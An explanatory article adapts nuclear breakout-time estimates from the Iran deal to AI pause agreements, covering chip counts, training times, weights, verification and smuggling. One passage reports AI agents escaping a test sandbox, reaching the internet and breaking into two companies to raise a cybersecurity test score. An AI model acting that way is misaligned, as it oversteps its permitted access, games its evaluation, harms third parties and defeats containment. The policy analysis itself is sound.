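# AI breakout time: how quickly an actor could reach a dangerous system

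## Where the idea of breakout time comes from

AI breakout time is how long an actor, starting with the resources it has now, would need to build a specified dangerous AI system once it had decided to. The actor might be a government, a company or a smaller group. Its resources include computer chips, existing AI models and people who know how to use both. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where governments have long measured the danger of a country's nuclear programme in months. In 2025 and 2026 the term began to appear in proposals for pausing AI development. One proposal, from September 2026, would model the pause on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

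### Latency and breakout

Arms control specialists call it latency when a country has everything it needs to make a nuclear weapon but does not have one. Iran is the usual example. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical competence to build a bomb but had not made the political decision to do so. The director of national intelligence told the Senate much the same in 2016.

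Some states stay latent on purpose. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe this as hedging, in which a state builds up its capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to build a weapon. A hedging state may turn to secret work if it thinks monitoring has weakened, and a state already working in secret may openly race to build a bomb if it fears exposure.

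Breakout is the move from latency to the weapon, and breakout time is how long that move would take. Nuclear analysts use the term more narrowly, for the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for one bomb. They leave out the work of building the bomb because it is harder to detect. Enriching uranium takes large plants and gives off emissions that instruments can pick up, whereas a few small laboratories can do the final assembly. Monitors have therefore concentrated on the material, as Allison and Herzog explain.

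### From centrifuges to months

Natural uranium is only 0.7% U-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and almost all the rest is U-238. Weapons-grade uranium is more than 90% U-235. Centrifuges raise the share of U-235 by spinning uranium gas very fast, which separates the slightly lighter U-235 from the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has a benchmark called the "significant quantity" for the amount of material one weapon takes. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of U-235, although the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* notes that a design with a lot of high explosive around the core can use somewhat less.

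Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, showed how the estimate works in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet that came out shortly before the 2015 deal. Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), and getting from natural uranium to one significant quantity takes about 5,000 of them. Iran then had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first-generation type, the IR-1. Each did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The breakout time is the work still to do, divided by the work that the machines do in a year:

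breakout time = work needed ÷ (centrifuges × yearly output of each) = 5,000 ÷ (9,000 × 1) ≈ 0.56 years

This gives a breakout time of six to seven months. The time is shorter if Iran starts with partly enriched uranium, because some of the 5,000 units of enrichment work have already been done. Heinonen's other cases show how much the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium each change the result.

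| IR-1 centrifuges running | From natural uranium | Using the stock of 3.5% uranium as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 (expected under the deal, by press reports) | about 9 months | 7 to 8 months, if the stock were cut to 500 kg |
| 9,000 (running at the time) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 (all those installed) | about 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |

Low enrichment percentages understate how much of the work is done, and a country can do almost all of its enriching before anyone would say it had broken out. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 20% enrichment, only four of those 142 remain, and the Arms Control Association puts the effort spent by that point at about 90% of the total. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, from Iran Watch, gives 480 SWU as the work needed to turn 60% uranium into fuel for five weapons. That is 96 SWU per weapon, about a fiftieth of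 Heinonen's figure for starting from natural uranium.

The division looks more precise than it is because analysts have to estimate its inputs. They must judge how well newer centrifuges perform, how quickly engineers can reconfigure the machines for higher enrichment, how many will break in the process and how much material will go to waste. Published estimates for the same month can differ for these reasons alone, and many assume the worst case.

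### How the Iran deal bought time

In 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further. US negotiators had instructions to extend the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

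To lengthen Iran's breakout time, negotiators limited each quantity in the calculation. Under an interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted or converted its existing stock. The full deal of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, then limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a 300-kilogram stock at that level for 15 years. For ten years, Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. The deal also restricted research on better centrifuges, because limiting their number would have been almost meaningless if each could do ten times the work.

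By Heinonen's figures, 5,060 centrifuges doing 1 SWU a year each would need just under twelve months starting from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock would shorten that time, and centrifuges running at 0.75 SWU would lengthen it, so "about a year" was a fair but rough estimate. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* also treats 1 SWU per centrifuge as reasonable and consistent with the US government's one-year figure. Before the deal, Heinonen had calculated that Iran's breakout time under it would be less than a year. But he assumed 6,500 centrifuges, a figure from press reports, and a stock of 500 kilograms, and the final text allowed fewer centrifuges and a smaller stock.

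Inspections could shorten the time before other countries knew what Iran's centrifuges were doing, but unlike the caps, they did not slow enrichment. Heinonen therefore divided breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran broke the limits openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to respond. If Iran tried to hide the breach, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse. A second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take another month. That would leave other governments three or four months to act, which he called extremely short.

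### What the one-year figure left out

The year covered only the time needed to produce the material. After producing enough enriched gas, Iran would still have had to convert it to powder, make a metal core from it, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that these steps would take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association adds that one untested bomb is of little military use, and that a state that wanted several would need more material and run a greater risk of discovery. Politicians who treated breakout time as the time to a usable weapon therefore made the danger look closer than it was.

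Omitting secret sites had the opposite effect. The formula counts only the centrifuges that inspectors know about, so a long breakout time at known sites gives little protection against a secret one. Heinonen called a breakout at hidden facilities a "sneak-out" and thought it the hardest violation to detect. In one version, Iran would make low-enriched uranium at a declared plant and finish enriching it at a small undeclared one, where the remaining work is modest. He pointed to the Soviet centrifuge programme, which ran for years without detection; the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, which inspectors did not catch promptly; and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant, which came as a surprise.

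Breakout time describes what a government could do if it chose, and doesn't account for intent. Iran's breakout time fell by half or more between 2019 and 2020, but the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Iran was trying to get relief from sanctions. The Arms Control Association argues that over-reliance on breakout time encourages people to look for a technical answer to what is ultimately a political decision. That warning is sound, but breakout time is still useful because intentions can change in a week, and if a government is still a year away from having the material for a weapon, other countries have time to respond.

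### After the deal

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran was still keeping to the deal's limits in January 2019, but from May of that year it exceeded them in steps, telling the IAEA before each one. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put the breakout time at 3.8 months in late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. By June 2020, published estimates ranged from three to six months. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. Iran Watch calculated that Iran's centrifuges could turn the 60% stock into fuel for five to eight weapons within two weeks. That estimate is undated but seems to describe the situation before June 2025.

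In that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence agencies had thought that Iran would need three to six months to make a weapon, and after the strikes they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald from May 2026. These estimates cover the time needed to make a finished bomb, so the year in them measures something different from the year that the 2015 deal secured. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, had not changed the assessment by May. Its main targets were conventional forces, and a former US intelligence analyst told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably deep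 underground.

In November 2026 large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no settlement. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council ruled out sending any of it abroad. Inspectors have not been inside the bombed facilities since June 2025. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

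Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning or soon after, before any inspector had arrived. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Heinonen's calculation requires the size of the stock and the number of machines. Outsiders can now verify neither, so estimates depend on the judgement of intelligence agencies.

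### Chips, training and weights

Applying this idea to AI requires a few terms. An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program works through enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and each operation is one FLOP.

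Training AI at the largest scale takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

Training takes more computing power than any other step in building a model. Once it is over, anyone who has the weights can run the model, or give it questions and tasks, with far less computing power. With enough chips, they can run many copies at once. They can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further at a small fraction of the original cost. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take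 them back.

### Computing power as the new uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares four inputs to AI development: data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Later proposals draw on this comparison. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Computing power is the easiest input for governments to control, because chips are physical objects that they can count and withhold, and large collections of chips are hard to hide.

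AI models and enriched uranium have similar production chains. Mines produce ore, mills turn the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn the yellowcake into uranium of low or high grade. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both chains are slow, difficult and expensive, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre roughly as they now track uranium, with serial numbers, inspections and satellite images.

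Chips should be easier to control than nuclear-related goods because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states. But chips are also harder to control in that they are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not find them. Much of what nuclear inspectors do depends on matching radiation to the known chemistry of uranium and plutonium. Governments built the nuclear controls over decades, largely in response to crises, and Sastry and colleagues hope AI policy will not repeat that history.

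The comparison is less exact when it comes to the uranium itself. A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, as Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. The material they process is data. This matters for breakout time because chips and centrifuges can be reused, whereas a bomb consumes its uranium. A country that has trained permitted models for years has therefore lost none of its ability to train a forbidden one. The closest thing to a stock of part-enriched uranium is the weights of a capable model, because the work that went into training them doesn't have to be repeated.

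Peaceful use of AI is also much harder to tell apart from preparation for something worse than it is with uranium. Uranium enriched to 3.67% suits a power station, while uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, so the enrichment level is evidence of purpose. AI chips offer no similar evidence, since the same data centre can serve a hospital, a bank and a chatbot, and a highly capable model has a far wider range of uses than enriched uranium. The Iran deal could require one country to give up about two thirds of its centrifuges with only a modest effect on everyone else, but a comparable cut in AI chips would affect most of the economy.

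Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart. The historical record suggests that leaked documents on bomb design were often not enough to build a bomb, because the reader still had to find fissile material. Someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights, however, has the product of the training run without needing the chips that produced it. Iran could get rid of its 20% uranium by diluting it or shipping it abroad, but deleting a model does not remove copies that others have already made. Sastry and colleagues regard the release of weights as a serious threat to any control regime based on chips, and want governments to act before capable weights are widely available.

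Another difference is that an AI breakout could speed up toward the end, because researchers already use AI models to help build their successors. Part-enriched uranium shortens the work that remains, but it does not make a centrifuge turn faster or help an engineer design a better one. If an AI breakout did speed up, an estimate that assumed a steady rate would be too long.

Finally, the nuclear calculation has a fixed target. The IAEA set the significant quantity at 25 kilograms, and the separative work needed to produce that much from natural uranium does not fall from one year to the next. Governments have not agreed which AI capability should count as the equivalent threshold, and better hardware and software keep reducing the cost of reaching any given capability.

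## What exactly is being timed

An estimate of AI breakout time means little unless it specifies the actor, the resources the actor starts with, the dangerous end point, and the event that starts the clock. All four were clear for the 2015 Iran deal. The actor was the Iranian government, starting with the centrifuges and uranium that the deal allowed. The end point was enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and the clock would start when Iran began enriching uranium for that bomb. Writers on AI often leave at least one of the four unspecified.

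The meaning of breakout time can shift even within a single report. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines it in the glossary as how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement. A passage on computing power uses the term for how long any actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, such as making a chip as good as an H100 or building a secret data centre. Elsewhere it means the time to succeed "once efforts start in earnest", or the time a country needs to advance secretly past a permitted level. By these definitions, North Korea learning to make advanced chips and an American company training a model slightly above a limit would both be breakouts, but an estimate for one would not help in estimating the other. The loose wording does little harm in the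 report, which uses the term in listing research questions, but a treaty would need one definition.

### The four parts of the definition

The actor matters because two organisations with the same chips can have very different breakout times. One may employ people who have already trained a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), while the other has to learn how. A government may also be able to take over companies' data centres, which would let it start with more computing power than any single company has.

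Starting resources are the chips, weights, data, methods and staff that the actor has on a given date or could quickly buy, download or steal. An analyst who counts only declared chips would miss any secret ones, just as the Iran calculation left out secret sites.

The end point is a system with a specified capability, or sometimes a specified use of that system. Proposals differ most on which end point to use.

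The natural time to start the clock is when the actor decides to build the system, but other countries rarely see that decision. If they see anything, it is the first prohibited act. Suppose a government decides in January, spends eight months on permitted preparation, and then begins a forbidden training run that takes three months. The breakout took eleven months from the decision, but only three months from the start of the forbidden run. Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by estimating in advance how long the actor would need if it decided today, given what it already has.

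### Lag, catch-up time, response window and overhang

Four other measures are easy to confuse with breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates most of them in an economic model of two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower is six months behind, but if the leader stops, it needs twelve months to catch up. This is because about 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from picking up the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, fewer of those ideas are left to pick up, until the follower has only its own, slower research.

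In the model, the leader stops when its AI can automate machine learning engineering. The table shows what happens if both countries then pause and keep to the agreement for a year while the world's computing power continues to double every six months.

| Measure | When the pause begins | After a year of pause |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | 6 months | 18 months |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | 8.6 months |
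| Response window, if the leader needs 2 months to restart | 10 months | 6.6 months |
| Follower's breakout time to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field | about 48 months | about 37 months |
| Overhang | none | four times the computing power |

The catch-up times come from Gan. The breakout times follow from his equations if the leader stays frozen throughout, and the 18-month lag comes from calendar dates. His inputs are assumptions, many of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures therefore illustrate how the measures differ and are not forecasts for real countries.

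Capability lag is how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. During a pause, it grows by a month every month, even though the gap in capability between the leader's and follower's models stays the same. Catch-up time falls, because a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. Lag can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This is a lag, and China might need more or less than seven months to catch up if America stopped.

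The response window is the part of a breakout in which other countries can detect it and act in time. In the table, the leader loses its position when the follower overtakes it, so the window is the catch-up time minus the two months the leader needs to restart. If the leader cared only about the follower reaching the far more capable system, the leader would have years to respond.

Overhang is the stock of resources that builds up unused during a pause and would speed up progress if the pause ended. In the example, it is the extra computing power that the agreement keeps out of research on stronger models. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* credits Tom Davidson, a critic of the group's pause plan, with the phrase "dry tinder" for it. Overhang is not itself a length of time, but it shortens breakout time. In the table, it takes eleven months off the follower's.

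### Four end points

The main concern in many proposals is AI that can do AI research without people. Such a system might harm nobody directly, but it could build successors that do, and it could quickly lead to something much more powerful. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that outdoes all human scientists. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months and the second only three, because better models speed up the research. The exact wording of this end point matters a great deal, since an AI that writes all of a laboratory's code may still depend on people to choose the experiments.

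Another end point is AI that materially helps an attacker cause mass casualties, for example by making a virus. The system only has to help someone who would otherwise have failed, which Barnett and Scher call "uplift", so it doesn't have to be better than the experts. To measure uplift, testers have to compare what people achieve with and without the model. This end point may need far less computing power than automated research. Barnett and Scher point out that if fine-tuning is enough to make a model dangerous, the threshold for a dangerous amount of computing power will be low. The September 2026 proposal to copy the Iran deal would count either automated research or help with biological attacks as dangerous, so the breakout time would be the time to reach whichever comes first.

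Passing a frozen frontier is a relative end point. If a pause holds the leading models at some level, an actor breaks out by secretly building a better one, even if both are harmless. Gan uses this end point and acknowledges its weakness. In his model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced system first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is a disaster only if the follower can do something with it.

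The most demanding end point is a lead long enough to be decisive. Barnett and Scher define a decisive strategic advantage as a position from which one actor could dominate the world without effective challenge. No one knows how long that lead would have to be, so Gan tries several values, from six to eighteen months of full-speed progress. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which breaking the rules even briefly lets an actor win before others can respond. If monitors could detect violations almost immediately, the actor would have to finish within hours.

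The same actor can be days from one of these end points and years from another. If two rival countries pause with the same models, either could pass the frozen frontier within days by secretly fine-tuning a model it already has, since any improvement would put it ahead. If a decisive lead means twelve months of full-speed progress, reaching it would still take that country a year, even using all its chips. A secret project would have far fewer chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project with 1.5% of existing AI chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Critics who call a pause hopeless because cheating takes days may therefore be talking about the same project as supporters who call it safe because cheating takes a decade.

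*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws the line much earlier than any of these. It calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if the model can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to develop a model that does, or could be modified to do either. Under this definition, a breakout is over as soon as a modifiable model exists, so the time needed to modify it doesn't count. The definition is cautious because governments have no good way to confirm that every copy of a trained model is gone, but it might also class many useful models as dangerous.

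### The stages of a breakout

An actor that starts with very little has to gather chips, prepare data and methods, train a model, fine-tune it and put it to use. Adding up the time for each stage usually overestimates the total, because some stages can overlap and some of the work may be finished before timing starts.

Gathering chips includes building a data centre to run them. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. An actor that already has a data centre can skip this stage. Barnett expects that governments might stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. The AI Futures Project has estimated that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States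 unambiguous evidence. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate.

Researchers can prepare data and methods while the data centre is under construction, or years earlier. Their experiments need far fewer chips than the final training run, and much of the work looks like ordinary research.

Training has to wait until enough chips and data are ready. Its length follows a formula much like the one for centrifuges:

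training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second from each)

In a large training run, an H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 of these chips about 29 days, and 1,000 of them about eight years. This calculation leaves out the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one, so it gives the minimum time for a given method and set of chips.

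Fine-tuning comes after training, but engineers can practice it on earlier models. For an actor that already has suitable weights, fine-tuning may be the only technical work left. According to Barnett, the actor may then need only a few chips to use the system, even if training took 10,000 or 100,000. Breakout time includes this last stage if the end point is a decisive lead, which requires the actor to use its system, but not if the end point is only a capability.

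In an invented but plausible example, building the data centre takes 12 months, preparing data and methods takes six, training takes three, and fine-tuning and deployment take one each. Done one after another, the stages take 23 months. If researchers prepare the data and methods during construction, the total falls to 17. An actor that already has its chips, data and methods ready needs five months, and one that already has the trained weights needs two.

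### A state that prepares lawfully

Suppose a state joins an agreement that limits training but allows it to build data centres, collect data and hire researchers. It does all of this openly, then begins a forbidden training run. Using the figures above, its breakout took 17 months if timed from the start of these preparations, or five if timed from the start of the run.

Five months is the more useful answer. The state had five months of work left when it broke the rules, so other countries had at most that long to stop it. The earlier year of building had cut its breakout time from 17 months to five without any violation, much as a growing stock of enriched uranium shortened Iran's. This is latency, and the state may not yet have decided to break the rules while it was preparing. Other countries would have to recalculate its breakout time as its resources grew, and respond to lawful changes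 before any breach.

A state can also leave the agreement legally. Finke recommends letting countries withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to rival the signatories and starts building a data centre. Four months matches the fastest construction so far, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. But a state that wanted to break out could prepare during the notice period and start training the day it ended. Because that state would never have violated the agreement, its breakout time has to be measured from the notice of withdrawal at the latest.

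Finke sees a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date. If AI developers are confident that governments will not renew the agreement, they can use its last months to get ready. He suggests the restrictions might have to cover preparation as well, which would make the agreement harder to enforce because preparation looks much like normal business.

### A group that downloads a dangerous model

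Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can already help people make a biological weapon. Barnett puts the size of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection. A small group with no experience training models could therefore have the system in an afternoon.

If the end point is possession of a model with that capability, breakout time is about two hours for the group and for everyone else, because the developer has already done the training, which was the long and visible part of the work. The breakout that mattered was the developer's, and governments had to act before the model was released.

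An analyst could choose a later end point, such as an attack, and estimate how long the group's remaining steps would take. The group may have to remove the model's safeguards and find chips to run it on, and it would certainly have to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Police and health agencies would want this estimate, but it is a poor guide to limiting AI development because most of the remaining delay has nothing to do with AI. A nuclear breakout estimate can end when an actor obtains fissile material and still give warning, because that material is hard to get, whereas an estimate that ends when a group downloads a model gives almost no warning.

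### A laboratory that does not know what it has

A laboratory might train a system that is past the end point without realising it. Timing that starts with a decision to build a dangerous system would never have begun, because nobody made that decision. But the laboratory's breakout time is zero, because it already has the system.

Someone who wants to use a system as a weapon must first find out what it can do, which adds a delay. If the danger is that the system acts on its own, there may be no such delay. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam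 Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. The incident shows that a leading laboratory can be wrong about whether an environment will contain a system. It was far from a catastrophe and does not show that the agents had passed any of the end points above.

This is the worst of the three cases for other governments, because there is no intent to detect and the laboratory cannot warn them of something it has not noticed.

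### Why a capability is harder to specify than a quantity of uranium

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and the result does not depend on who holds it or how hard they try to use it. Engineers can calculate the size of a planned training run in FLOP just as precisely, but they cannot predict everything the finished model will be able to do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, observed that new capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as developers make models larger. It proposed that developers test each model and pause certain work whenever one fails. This can stop a dangerous model from spreading or growing stronger, but the test comes after at least some of the training, when the model may already have reached the end point.

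Tests can also miss capabilities. A model that fails a task may succeed if it runs for longer, has better tools or goes through a little more training, so a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions. Success is better evidence, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a real attacker. Some researchers hope that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does, but Barnett and Scher say it is unclear whether such signs will always appear first.

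Barnett concludes that there are no clear points of no return and that governments should therefore act early, which leaves open how early. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a global halt to frontier AI, but readers can accept the uncertainty he describes without sharing that aim. A limit set well below the feared capability allows for surprises but also rules out systems that would have turned out to be harmless. Finke notes that broad restrictions would give up potential benefits of AI.

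Proposals for a pause often deal with the problem by limiting something inspectors can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to halt the advance of dangerous capabilities largely by restricting the scale of training. Training size can go into a formula, as separative work did for Iran, but nobody can yet say how many FLOP it takes to train a model that automates AI research or helps someone start a pandemic.

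## Computing power left idle, repurposed or hidden

How fast an actor can train a model depends on how many chips it can use, and during a pause it might draw on three kinds. Some declared chips stand idle, either because the pause has stopped their work or because nobody has installed them yet. Many more declared chips serve customers and could switch to training. The rest are undeclared. Monitors may not know these chips exist, so other governments have to guess how many there are, though they can count the declared ones.

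### From chips to days

The 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations that an H100 does each second in a large training run are about 40% of its top speed, which is 9.9 × 10¹⁴. Engineers call this share utilisation. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and analysts often assume 40%. With utilisation shown separately, the formula for training time becomes:

days = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × top speed of each × utilisation × 86,400)

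The last number is the seconds in a day.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At their combined top speed of 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, the chips would need 63 million seconds, or about 730 days, so MIRI's figure implies 100% utilisation. Real training runs do not reach that, and at 40% the same run would take five years.

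In a much larger example, smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to a median estimate. If a single owner ran all of it at 40% utilisation, it would do 2.6 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second and finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. That run would be about twice the size of the largest on record at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

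Both results could be too long because they assume the chips' top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips can work about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) doubles the speed in its calculation.

The 44-day estimate could also be far too short, because it assumes that all 660,000 chips can work on one run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many it can bring together for one laboratory. If hundreds of separate buyers held the chips, one owner would first have to gather them, and would need buildings, power and fast connections for them.

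### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If chips take an average of three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases these totals on earnings reports, company statements, analysts' research and press coverage. It counts only the largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

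Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If the total stock of computing power also grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, though this is an extrapolation. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

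With this growth, a secret project that takes a fixed share of new production gets more computing power every year. But a stock of chips hidden before an agreement becomes a smaller share of the world total if other countries keep building, which only some pause proposals would allow.

### Declared chips

Idle chips offer the fastest start because the buildings, power supply and network are already in place. At the end of 2025, about four million H100-equivalents were waiting for installation, if the estimates above are right. A pause would also idle chips that laboratories had been using for research and training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which owners switch off any chips whose work inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors continuously check that those chips stay off. Similarly, the Iran deal let Iran keep about 1,000 centrifuges installed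 but did not allow it to enrich uranium with them. Inspectors would probably notice if an owner switched the chips back on, but they would have little time to respond.

Chips that serve customers are a much bigger reserve. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. It used them for research and to serve around a billion people. If OpenAI could put all of them on a single run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days.

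A complete switch would be hard to keep secret, because a billion people would notice if their chatbot stopped working, but a partial switch would be easier to hide. A tenth of those chips could finish the same run in less than six months, and customers might notice only slower answers or tighter limits on use. To detect this, monitors would have to compare the work each data centre reports with the work its chips do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several ways to do this, using security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, or sensors that measure their power use. But they expect that determined states could get around all of these until much more research and testing is done.

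A government could also combine the chips of several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of those in operation. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count, and rented much of it to others. Berg and Ho estimate that a single organisation controlling American chips would have four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project, even without new power plants.

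Berg and Ho's larger scenario adds spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, about 0.8% of US economic output a year. By the end of 2027 this would give the project 27 million H100-equivalents and allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find the power, but they warn that engineers would need time for test runs before scaling up that much. They also assume ample money and political support. They were studying an open race rather than a breach of a pause, but a government that left an agreement could follow the same route.

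### Smuggled chips

Some chips are already missing from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world stock and a third of China's AI computing power.

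Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The first follows chips as they leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered the 282,000 figure because some allegations may be false or overstated and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

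Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

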